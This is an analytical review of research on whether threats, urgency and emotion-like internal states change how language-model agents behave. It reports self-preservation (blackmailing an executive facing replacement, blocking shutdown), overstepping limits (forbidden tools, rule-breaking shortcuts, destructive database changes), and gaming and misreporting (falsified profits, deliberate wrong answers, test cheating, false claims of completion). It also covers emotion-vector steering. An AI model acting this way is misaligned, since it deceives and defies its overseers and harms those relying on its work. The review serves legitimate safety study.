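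A smaller, informal experiment on six open-weight models used separate prompts for threat and urgency. The threat prompt threatened to end the session permanently, and the urgent prompt told the model to "prioritize speed". Relative to no framing, scores on Python problems rose by 2.6% with the threat and 1.5% with the urgent prompt. On difficult science questions, they fell by 1.2% and 6.8%. The typical error was about 3% for the Python problems and 9% for the science questions, so none of these differences is strong evidence of an effect. The threat prompt also began with "Do this now", so the experiment did not completely separate threat from urgency.

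### Threats before exam questions

Meincke and colleagues used blunter threats, telling the model that the user would punch it, report it to HR or kick a puppy if it answered wrong. In other prompts, they offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or said the question was very important to the user's career. They compared eight such prompts with a plain one on 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions. Five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, each answered every question 25 times with every prompt. Newer models have since replaced all five.

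Testing eight prompts on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each exam. Five differences were statistically significant on the science exam and ten on the engineering exam, when chance alone would produce about two on each, so the prompts probably had some effect. But 14 of those 15 differences came from the two Gemini models, and some were increases while others were decreases. For example, the cancer prompt adapted from Windsurf raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly 10 points, but that prompt combined so many elements that we can't tell which one helped.

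Meincke and colleagues also found large swings on single questions, with gains of up to 36 percentage points and losses of up to 35. They conclude that a prompt can help with one question and harm another, and that nobody can predict which. Many of these swings could be due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right whatever the prompt, its scores in two sets of 25 attempts will typically differ by about 14 points (√(2 × 0.25 / 25) = 0.14). Among 198 such questions, the largest gain would be nearly 40 points by chance alone. Most questions are probably less uncertain than this, so some of the swings may be real, but a 36-point swing alone isn't good evidence that the prompt had an effect.

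Only one prompt explicitly threatened the model with replacement. It was written as an email from one person to another, warning that the model "will need to be shut down and replaced" unless it got the question right in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models' engineering scores fell sharply, as did the older model's science score. Meincke and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had responded to the email instead of answering the question.

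This is evidence of distraction, which is almost the opposite of narrowing onto the main task. It fits attentional control theory, in which worry makes people more distractible, better than it fits threat rigidity. A simpler explanation is that the email was addressed to a person and asked that person to submit a question to the model, so a weak model could easily have mistaken the email for the thing it had to answer. An email in the same format but without a threat might have hurt performance just as much. Without that comparison, we can't conclude much about threats from this result, though it is a good reason to keep irrelevant correspondence out of a prompt.

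### Why longer answers are not more thorough

Some evidence seems to show that threats make models work harder. Samancioglu (2025), in *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models*, collected 3,390 answers from versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, from translation to legal reasoning. Some answers became much longer and more formal when prompts contained what the paper calls threats. One answer about sorting a list in Python grew to about 14 times its normal length (a 1,302% increase).

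Several of these "threats" aren't threats, however. Apart from a neutral control, the experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | Example of the cue | Does it threaten harm? |
|---|---|---|
| General | "serious consequences" | Yes, but doesn't specify the harm |
| Humanity | "people will be harmed" | Yes, to other people |
| Authority | "supervisor demands" | No, it is an order |
| Role | "you are the expert" | No |
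| Time | "urgent deadline" | No, it is a time limit |

The longer sorting answer came from the authority condition, which told Claude it was an expert. That condition also produced the largest changes when Claude was asked to evaluate a policy. Its answers became 173% longer, its use of formal language rose by 1,336%, and its score for certainty fell by 78%. These changes followed Claude being called an expert, so they are hardly evidence of the effects of fear.

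The measures are also a poor guide to quality. Samancioglu counted characters, words and sentences, and used a dictionary to score how analytical or certain the wording was. None of these scores depends on whether the answer is right. For example, a 60-word report on the program that crashes when a customer's name contains an accented letter might name the faulty step and two other files with the same mistake. A 600-word report might repeat the error message, explain what accented letters are and recommend careful testing, but discuss only the line that crashed. The longer report would score higher for length and probably for formality, although the search behind it was narrower.

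Lower certainty is just as hard to interpret. An agent that has considered three explanations should write "might" more often than one that settled on the first. If threats do reduce certainty, dictionary scores can't show whether the model is keeping more possibilities open or using vague language defensively.

Samancioglu also reports that 176 individual responses, or 5.2%, improved significantly. This can't be right as stated, because the test compares group averages and cannot show that a single response improved significantly. The paper also uses two different formulas to calculate effects. A 100% effect means a change equal to the normal spread of scores in one formula and a doubled score in the other, which is a reason to treat the largest percentages with caution.

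### The threat or the order attached to it

Fear-framed prompts usually contain orders as well as threats. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) separated the two, using 291 tasks and 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some tasks, the model had to recognise that a question had no answer. In others, the question was ambiguous and the model had to ask what the user meant. The rest presented a draft solution and asked the model to find any errors.

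Kumar wrote 30 threats, including threats to shut the model down and replace it. For each kind of task, he also wrote an order to do the wrong thing. For questions without an answer, he ordered the model to choose a letter from A to D and not claim that it lacked information. For ambiguous questions, he ordered it not to ask for clarification. For the draft solutions, he told it that the solution was correct and that it should not report errors.

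Without the order, the threats changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every model. Most models also had space to reason in writing before answering in this test, which might have softened the effect of a threat. But the threat also made little difference to the three models designed to reason at length, which received it without that addition.

The order reduced accuracy far more than the threat did. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost compared with no threat and no order. In the "order alone" condition, a harmless message replaced the threat.

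| Model | Order alone | Threat and order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-80B | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Kumar concludes that the order, not the threat, causes the collapse. This fits five of the eight models that lost significant accuracy. Adding the threat even reduced the loss for Gemini and GPT-5.4. Kumar suggests that a threat may make these models more defensive and so less willing to follow the order.

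For the other three, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama and Gemma 3 27B, adding the threat at least doubled the loss, and in DeepSeek V4 Pro the loss more than tripled. Kumar collected the two columns in separate runs, but the models' normal accuracy differed by less than 2 points between runs, which is too little to explain gaps of 9 to 21 points. In these models the threat seems to have strengthened the order's effect, although the threat alone did almost nothing. A developer who tested threats and orders only separately would miss this.

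Kumar calls the result "cognitive collapse", which is misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro was as accurate under threat as before on questions that had an answer. On questions without one, its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.7% because it chose a letter, as the prompt had told it to, and Kumar scored that as a failure. There may be good reasons to want a model that refuses such an order, but obeying it doesn't mean the model failed to reason.

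The same problem limits what the experiment shows about narrowing. Finding errors in a draft resembles a search for hidden issues, and a model that stops asking for clarification takes in less information. Even the two Claude models, which otherwise resisted the order, asked for clarification less often when the prompt combined it with the threat. On the clarification tasks, of which there were only 33, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 20 points and Haiku's by 14. But the prompt had forbidden questions, so the result can't show that the threat alone would have stopped them.

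A follow-up experiment measured how often eight models declined to make something up when asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Zynthoria. The pressure on the models increased in five steps.

| Instruction in the prompt | Declined to make something up |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 87.6% |
| Try to answer even if uncertain | 90.7% |
| Do not say "I don't know" | 64.7% |
| Always answer and never refuse | 53.7% |
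| Comply or be replaced | 51.5% |

The biggest change came when the prompt forbade the model to admit that it didn't know. Adding the threat of replacement changed the resistance rate by only 2 points, even though the rate was already down to about half and could have fallen much further.

The threat had a much larger effect on questions about invented drugs, legal cases and hardware. The models declined to answer these 70.5% of the time when told never to refuse, and 44.8% when also threatened. This could mean that threats weaken the extra caution that models learn for medical and legal questions. But the evidence is thin. Five of the eight models scored exactly 57.1% before the threat, which suggests that each score came from only a handful of answers. The two methods of scoring the answers also agreed only slightly more often than chance.

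For a debugging agent, the practical lesson is more about the orders in a prompt than the threats. Suppose a prompt threatens the agent with losing its job if it fails and forbids it to report that it could not find the cause. An agent that obeys has to name a cause even when the evidence doesn't identify one. It might settle on the line that crashed, which would look to a researcher like the early commitment to one explanation that the theory predicts. The agent could well do the same if the prompt kept the order but dropped the threat.

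Orders can also widen an investigation, as WUJI's order to exhaust all options may have done. A comparison between a threatening prompt and no prompt can therefore favour either theory, depending on which orders the prompt includes. Kumar's design avoids this problem, but only for single answers.

### Earlier experiments on stress and anxiety

In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the inverted U in language models. They wrote 100 system prompts based on theories of stress at work, and 20 people rated each one from 1 to 10 for stress. Seven models then took a range of tests with the prompts in place. Shen and colleagues report that the models did best at moderate stress, as the popular version of the Yerkes-Dodson law predicts.

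The clearest case was Llama-3-8B, a small model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 27.5% with the least stressful prompts and 56.0% at level 5. The lower score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though the model could answer far more questions correctly. The least stressful prompts may therefore have disrupted the way it gave its answers, which would have little to do with arousal. From level 5 to level 10, the score fell only 3 points, to 53.0%, which is less than the usual difference between prompts at the same level.

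Phi-3, another small model, scored between 69.8% and 70.1% on the same exam at every level of stress, which is hard to call an inverted U. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some models reacted less than others. Most of the theories behind the prompts are also not specifically about threats, and cover heavy workloads, lack of control and poor rewards as well.

*Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared encouragement, challenges and criticism on three older models. One of the critical prompts was "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." On nine difficult reasoning tasks, criticism raised GPT-3.5's average score from 56.6% to 58.5%, while encouragement raised it to 60.0%. Almost all of the gain from criticism came from one task, which required tracking seven objects as people swapped them.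 Without that task, the average was 61.1% with the original prompt and 61.3% with criticism.

One early experiment did measure something like search. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, asked GPT-3.5 to write about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a neutral fact. The model then played ten turns of a game with two slot machines with unknown average payouts. On each turn, it could stay with the machine that had paid better so far or try the other one.

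In this first version of the paper, GPT-3.5 explored more after the anxious text than after the happy text. It did more directed exploration, which means trying the machine it knew less about. The difference was larger for random exploration, in which choices become less consistent as uncertainty grows. The model also relied less on the machine that seemed better. Threat rigidity would predict the opposite, since an anxious player should stick with what has worked before. However, several of the studies of anxious people playing similar games also found more exploration.

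This result doesn't show that anxiety increases exploration, because the analysis compared anxiety with happiness and left out the neutral text. Happiness may have reduced exploration while anxiety did nothing. The model's winnings give this reading some support. They were higher after the happy text than after the neutral one, but Coda-Forno and colleagues report no significant difference between the anxious and neutral texts. With only two machines, more exploration may also just mean more switching back and forth, and a debugging agent that switched between two files at random would not be searching widely. The experiment also didn't threaten GPT-3.5, but only had it write about being anxious.

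Later work repeated the finding that disturbing text changes how a model describes itself. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that stories of trauma raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported, and that relaxation exercises lowered it, though not to its original level. Reported anxiety is at best a check on whether the prompt affected the model, because a model can answer a questionnaire differently and still open the same files during an investigation.

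### What prompting guides advise

Developers' official advice has moved away from forceful wording, mainly because newer models follow instructions too readily. *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Forceful wording that was once needed to get a model to use a tool may now make it use the tool too often, so the guidance is to "dial back any aggressive language".

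Anthropic uses "aggressive language" to mean phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", which is an order in capital letters and contains no threat. The problem it describes is also the opposite of rigidity, because the model does too much of what it is told to do. An agent ordered this way to search the documentation might do so on every task, even when it doesn't help, and so look in more places without necessarily finding more faults.

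Anthropic's older *Claude 4 best practices* suggested telling the model "Don't hold back. Give it your all." to get more elaborate website designs. The same passage suggested asking for as many relevant features as possible, so the encouragement came with an instruction, much as the threats in *pua* do. Anthropic's more recent *Prompting best practices*, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, recommends giving the model a role in the system prompt. Its example simply calls the model a helpful coding assistant that specialises in Python.

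A philosopher at Anthropic has advised people to watch their tone with Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'*, she believes that a harsh start or repeated aggressive correction can make Claude defensive, and that a long list of prohibitions can make it check every step too much and give cautious, diluted answers. She knows the model well, but her opinion doesn't come from a controlled experiment. It also doesn't clearly support threat rigidity, because an agent that checks every step too much might open more files than a relaxed one.

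## Do threatened agents cut corners instead?

A threat could make an agent behave worse without narrowing its search. With the program that crashes when a customer's name contains an accented letter, a threatened agent might read every relevant file, find the bug hard to fix, and delete the failing test. It might also claim to have run a check that it never ran. A developer should worry about either, but neither is threat rigidity, because the agent has taken in as much information as it would have without the threat.

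Several groups have run simulations in which they threatened tool-using agents and recorded how often the agents broke rules or deceived the people they worked for.

### Agents that faced replacement

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at an invented company. In one version, the model read that a better system with the same goals would replace it that day. It also came across private information that it could use to blackmail the executive in charge. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 78%, while GPT-4.1 and three other models almost never did. When the emails contained no threat and no conflict over goals, no model used blackmail.

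The threat of replacement was therefore enough to change how some models behaved. But Anthropic wrote the scenario so that honest options seemed unavailable, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. It also repeatedly revised the prompts to make misconduct more likely in two of its own models. The percentages are a poor guide to what agents do in ordinary work, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

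In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a threat closer to a fear-framed prompt. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, managed a company's financial data and reported its annual results. The researchers warned each agent in the system prompt that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses. Each model did the job five times, for a total of 20 runs. Every report was accurate in the two profitable years. In the next three years, all loss-making, the agents reported false profits in 7, 10 and then 14 of the 20 runs, and they often changed the underlying records too.

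The striking rise is between good and bad years under the same threat, so it doesn't isolate the threat's effect. An agent might also hide a loss because it treats a loss as a failed task. The agent only kept the accounts, so it had no honest way to turn a loss into a profit, and Lu and colleagues had also let it know that its work might not be fully monitored.

In the most recent study, *SURVIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent must report that its own dose checks are faulty, although the report will get it shut down. They counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and 26.4% of 6,944 episodes met that definition. In 70% of those episodes,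 the step the person needed never took place.

Newer models were not reliably better. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and also low for Claude Opus 5.5, but it was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (64%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (61%), both well above the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro often acted covertly or intervened to stop the shutdown. Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly stalled, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which might be sensible.

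Zhang and colleagues also lowered eight pressures one at a time in 12 of the scenarios. Reducing the threat from permanent deletion to restriction had the largest effect, cutting the share of episodes in which the agent blocked the needed step from 24% to 12%. Five other changes had smaller effects, such as ensuring that the work would get done without the agent. Telling the agent that an outside reviewer would see its actions made no clear difference. The milder threat reduced blocking by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly at all for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

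A threatened agent may make mistakes on purpose. In one comparison, agents took a short knowledge test. When a high score meant replacement and deletion, they deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. A researcher who saw only the scores might mistake these deliberate errors for evidence that the threat had narrowed the agents' attention.

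Unlike an agent told "if you fail, you will be replaced", the pharmacy agent can't save itself by working harder, because doing its job properly leads to its shutdown. A fear-framed prompt offers survival in return for good work, so it gives the agent less reason to resist and perhaps more reason to fake success.

### Threatening words and blocked routes

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish two sources of pressure. One is language, such as a threat or an urgent command in the prompt. The other arises during the work, even without a threat, when the agent finds it can't reach its goal within the rules. It may run out of time or money, or a tool it needs may keep failing.

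In the paper's main example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a plane. It checks every rail route, finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, and tries again before breaking the rule and booking a flight as an "exception".

Their experiment doesn't separate the two sources, however, because the high-pressure tasks combined a blocked route with urgent wording. GPT-4o followed 71% of the applicable rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, but the wording could have caused part of this drop. Jiang and Tang also report that without the urgent wording, the agent in the Tokyo case refused to break the rule, so the blocked route alone was not enough in that case.

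*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, has the same problem. It gave 12 models simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. Each task had a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and the system prompt named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by using the forbidden one. The agent then received up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last.

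| Kind of pressure | What the messages conveyed at their strongest |
|---|---|
| Time | Less than an hour remains |
| Money | The organisation is close to bankruptcy |
| Lack of resources | The agent has almost no computing power left |
| Self-preservation | Someone is about to replace the agent |
| Power | Success will bring the agent great influence |
| Weak oversight | Nobody is likely to notice a violation |

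On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks before any of these messages and in 46.9% by the end. The final rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, including the promise of influence, which isn't a threat. This makes it hard to attribute the increase to fear of replacement in particular.

Some of the increase may not come from the messages either, because agents had more chances to use the forbidden tool as the test went on. An agent had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, and a single use counted against it. GPT-4o used the tool in 4.7% of tasks before the messages began. With the same risk at each of the 13 stages, it would have used the tool in 1 − 0.953¹³ = 46.5% of tasks, close to the actual 46.1%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, but its actual rate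 was 78%, so the messages probably did affect that model. The calculation is rough because some tasks are more tempting than others. A group that received neutral messages would have made the results much easier to interpret.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was too small. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that normally broke the rules, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The study varied the wording and the available route separately, with 210 runs for each version of the tasks.

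| Change to the task | Change in use of the shortcut (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 |
| Allow the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Add a threat to the agent's existence to the critical task | −0.5 |

Agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 runs when the official route worked and 37 when it didn't. The wording had no visible effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of critical stakes runs from about −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points, so any plausible effect is far smaller than that of blocking the official route. Most agents still followed the rule when the route was blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in any version, while two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all cases.

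The evidence that blocked routes lead agents to cut corners is therefore stronger than the evidence that threatening words do. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested the wording only while the official route was open, and a threat might matter more once the agent is stuck. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) propose a formula in *Agentic Pressure* that would produce this effect. To get the pressure on an agent, they divide the work still required by the resources left, then multiply the result by the urgency of the prompt. If an agent has five times the resources it needs, doubling the urgency raises the pressure from 0.2 to 0.4. If it has only half of what it needs, the pressure rises from 2 to 4. The formula is conceptual and not meant for calculating real values, but it would explain why wording had no effect in one experiment and seemed to matter in the Tokyo case. Anthropic's blackmail results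 also came from scenarios in which the threatened model seemed to have no honest way out.

The blocked route is also easier for developers to fix. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

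### How narrowing differs from cutting corners

Four agents could handle the accented-letter crash in quite different ways. The numbers below are invented.

| Agent | Steps | Files read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 8 | Repairs the cause and reports two related faults |
| Narrowed | 20 | 2 | Repairs the crash but misses the related faults |
| Corner-cutting | 5 | 2 | Makes the test pass without repairing anything |
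| Rule-breaking | 30 | 10 | Repairs the cause by changing a file it had orders to leave alone |

The narrowed agent and the corner-cutting agent differ in how long they keep working. The rule-breaking agent searches more widely than any of the others, which is almost the opposite of what threat-rigidity theory predicts, although a developer may well be angrier with it than with the narrowed agent.

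Most of the misconduct in these studies looks more like rule-breaking than rigidity. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined, the agent tried the official route before taking a shortcut. Their prompts didn't mention the shortcut, so the agent had to find it among the files and tools. A rigid agent should have kept repeating the official procedure.

A defender of the theory could argue that finishing the task is itself the agent's dominant response. Developers train agents on tasks where success earns a reward, so an agent under pressure might fall back on finishing by any means. This is plausible, but it would let the theory explain both an agent that repeats the official procedure and one that abandons it.

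Some of the results resemble an early end to the search. In 35% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found agents that described an unfinished submission as complete. A threat could encourage this if an agent can escape it by appearing to succeed. Researchers have steered models with "desperate" and "calm" vectors to see whether an emotion-like state contributes. But Zhang and colleagues note that some apparent self-preservation, such as ending a conversation too soon, comes from limited ability.

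None of these studies measures breadth of investigation. Sehwag and colleagues come closest. They counted how many times an agent tried the permitted tool before using the forbidden one, an average of 2.9, but this reflects persistence with a single tool. An agent with only two ways to finish has little room to vary how widely it searches. Lu and colleagues' accounting agent could report the loss or hide it, and Anthropic deliberately left its models with few alternatives.

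A better test would block the obvious route but leave a second permitted route that an agent could find only by reading further. Half the agents would receive a threat. If the threat made them rigid, they would keep trying the blocked route. If it made them cut corners, they would take a shortcut or claim success. If it made them search harder, more of them would find the second route.

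## Does a language model have anything that does the work of fear?

Language models have internal patterns that correspond to fear, desperation and calm, and researchers can change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. In that limited sense, a model can contain something that functions partly like fear. But the main experiments on these patterns did not measure how widely an agent searches. In some of the experiments, states resembling fear made a model more careful or quicker to raise an alarm, which is not what threat-rigidity theory would predict.

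### How Anthropic found the emotion vectors

A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the network's layers update in turn. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that correspond to particular emotions.

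They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should have become clear. Finally, they subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left whatever was distinctive about each one:

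v(afraid) = average activations in stories about fear − average activations across all emotions

The result is an emotion vector. Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands. If they averaged 5 and 2 in stories about fear, and 3 and 3 across all the emotions, the "afraid" vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Researchers look for fear in a new text by checking how far the model's activations point in that direction. They steer the model by adding some of the vector to its activations while the model runs. Adding half of this one would change activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5).

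Sofroniew and colleagues also removed patterns that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would depend less on features unrelated to emotion.

### What makes the "afraid" vector rise

To check whether a vector made this way only detects emotional words, the researchers wrote a message in which a user reports taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. In another version, the user said they felt "really great" after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg, and the "terrified" vector was still more active for the larger dose.

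The vectors therefore respond to danger in a situation as well as to frightened language, which is a little like appraisal in people. But the danger in these messages was to the user, and the vectors may not respond the same way to a threat to replace the model.

The vectors are also local, meaning they track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though the model can still use emotional information from earlier text. A threat in a system prompt might therefore activate the "afraid" vector while the model reads it, but not while the agent opens its tenth file.

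*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour. It stresses that they do not show whether a model feels anything.

For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic measured how several models reacted to 450 questions about their own circumstances, including whether they minded being retired or shut down. In most models, these questions produced more sadness and less joy than factual questions did, at about the levels produced by messages from mildly distressed users. Mythos Preview reacted less negatively to questions about itself than to those users' messages. No topic, including shutdown, stood out as especially negative for any model.

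These were polite questions, so they don't show how a model would react to "if you fail, you will be replaced". A more informative test would put that sentence in a system prompt and measure the "afraid" vector while the agent works. Anthropic has continued to measure emotion activations; *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a review of Claude Opus 4.8's system card, lists a section on them.

### Steering a model towards desperation

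Anthropic tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering a model in a blackmail scenario, in which an email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate was 72% when the model was steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and 0% with the opposite steering. The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone.

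The same two vectors affected cheating on programming tasks that could not be solved honestly. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, the model cheated more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm".

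The model's tone did not reliably reflect its internal state. When Anthropic reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When Anthropic increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A researcher who reads an agent's transcript to check whether a threat affected it could therefore miss the effect.

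These results suggest one way a threat could encourage an agent to cut corners, but they are not evidence that the agent would search less. To cheat on the list-adding task, the model had to notice that all the tests shared a mathematical property, which an honest solution would not have used.

Desperation also differs from fear. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, while the "nervous" vector does the same for "anxiety", which is arguably closer to fear. Desperation encouraged blackmail, but nervousness seems to have held it back, since reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common. Anthropic suggests it was as if the model had lost its hesitation. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

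An independent project, *Gemotions*, repeated much of this work on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. It ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each condition.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Away from "calm" | 91% |
| Towards "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Towards "calm" | 82% |

The order matches Anthropic's, but the differences are too small to support the claim in *Gemotions* that they prove the vectors influence behaviour. Even the largest, 9 points, has a standard error of about 5, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 6% of the time. The high starting rate left little room for an increase but plenty for a decrease, and "calm" reduced blackmail by only 4 points. Stronger steering might have had a clearer effect. For now, the evidence that desperation drives blackmail comes mainly from one model.

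### When calm makes an agent careless

A second experiment by Anthropic, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, complicates the idea that calm is safer. Anthropic took transcripts of coding sessions in which an earlier version of that model had done something destructive without permission, such as changing a live database when the user had asked only for a diagnosis. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and let the model continue under different kinds of steering.

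Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Even without steering, positive emotions were on average more active just before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think.

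Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected. It suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and reflect, much as unhappy people tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. Perhaps the blackmail result was different because blackmail was a response to a threat, whereas the coding agent did damage by going ahead without thinking.

The coding result is probably the better guide to a debugging agent because it comes from transcripts of real programming work. It suggests that a frightened agent might hesitate more, but the agent could spend that extra deliberation on a single file.

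Two other transcripts in the system card show what an agent under strain may do, and the behavior in the first looks a lot like rigidity. Mythos Preview was trying to prove a mathematical statement that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case. The model went over that approach 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof.

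In the other case, a tool that should have run commands returned nothing. "Desperate" built up gradually over 847 attempts, but the model persisted without much rigidity, trying increasingly strange workarounds such as sending information through the system that looks up internet addresses. Anthropic reports that high levels of "desperate" and "frustrated" often accompany repetitive loops of reasoning, but repeated failure could cause both. Nobody had threatened the model in either case.

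### Arousal is harder to find than unpleasantness

Easterbrook's hypothesis depends on arousal, so it matters whether a model's "afraid" vector contains anything like arousal or is simply unpleasant.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main axes along which their 171 vectors differed. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and roughly separated intense emotions from quiet ones. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, the first axis had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings of how pleasant the emotion was, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of how arousing it was.

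The resemblance to human ratings is real, but it doesn't show that the model has emotions, because a model could learn from novels how emotions relate to one another without having any itself. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the resemblance surprising, and they expect that a much simpler program for comparing words might produce a similar pattern.

The evidence for arousal is weaker elsewhere. *Gemotions* reproduced the pleasantness axis in Gemma, but its second axis separated stubborn and vengeful emotions from peaceful and nostalgic ones, which is not quite the same as arousal. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used a different model's activations to predict how people had rated photographs. The activations explained 73% of the variation in pleasantness but only 30% in arousal.

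Anthropic's training may reduce arousal in its models. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained to behave as an assistant, it showed high-intensity emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less, and "gloomy" and "reflective" more.

### The parts of fear affect replanning differently

One study did steer arousal directly and measure how an agent worked. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called E-STEER and applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They steered valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal, and dominance (the sense of being in control) rather than individual emotions. Each of the three dimensions ran from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral.

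They built a simple agent with three parts. The first made a plan, the second decided whether to replace it and chose the final answer, and the third carried out the steps. At an arousal of +3, the agent replanned 46.0% less often than in the neutral state, but it completed 16.7% more tasks. The drop in replanning is one of the few results that look like threat rigidity in a model.

The agent seems to have replanned less because it became more willing to go ahead with plans of about the same quality, and doing so often worked out well. Better first plans probably don't explain the drop, since the share of plans that the agent could carry out was at most 0.3% above neutral at every level of arousal.

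Fear combines high arousal with low valence and low dominance, and these do not all affect replanning in the same way.

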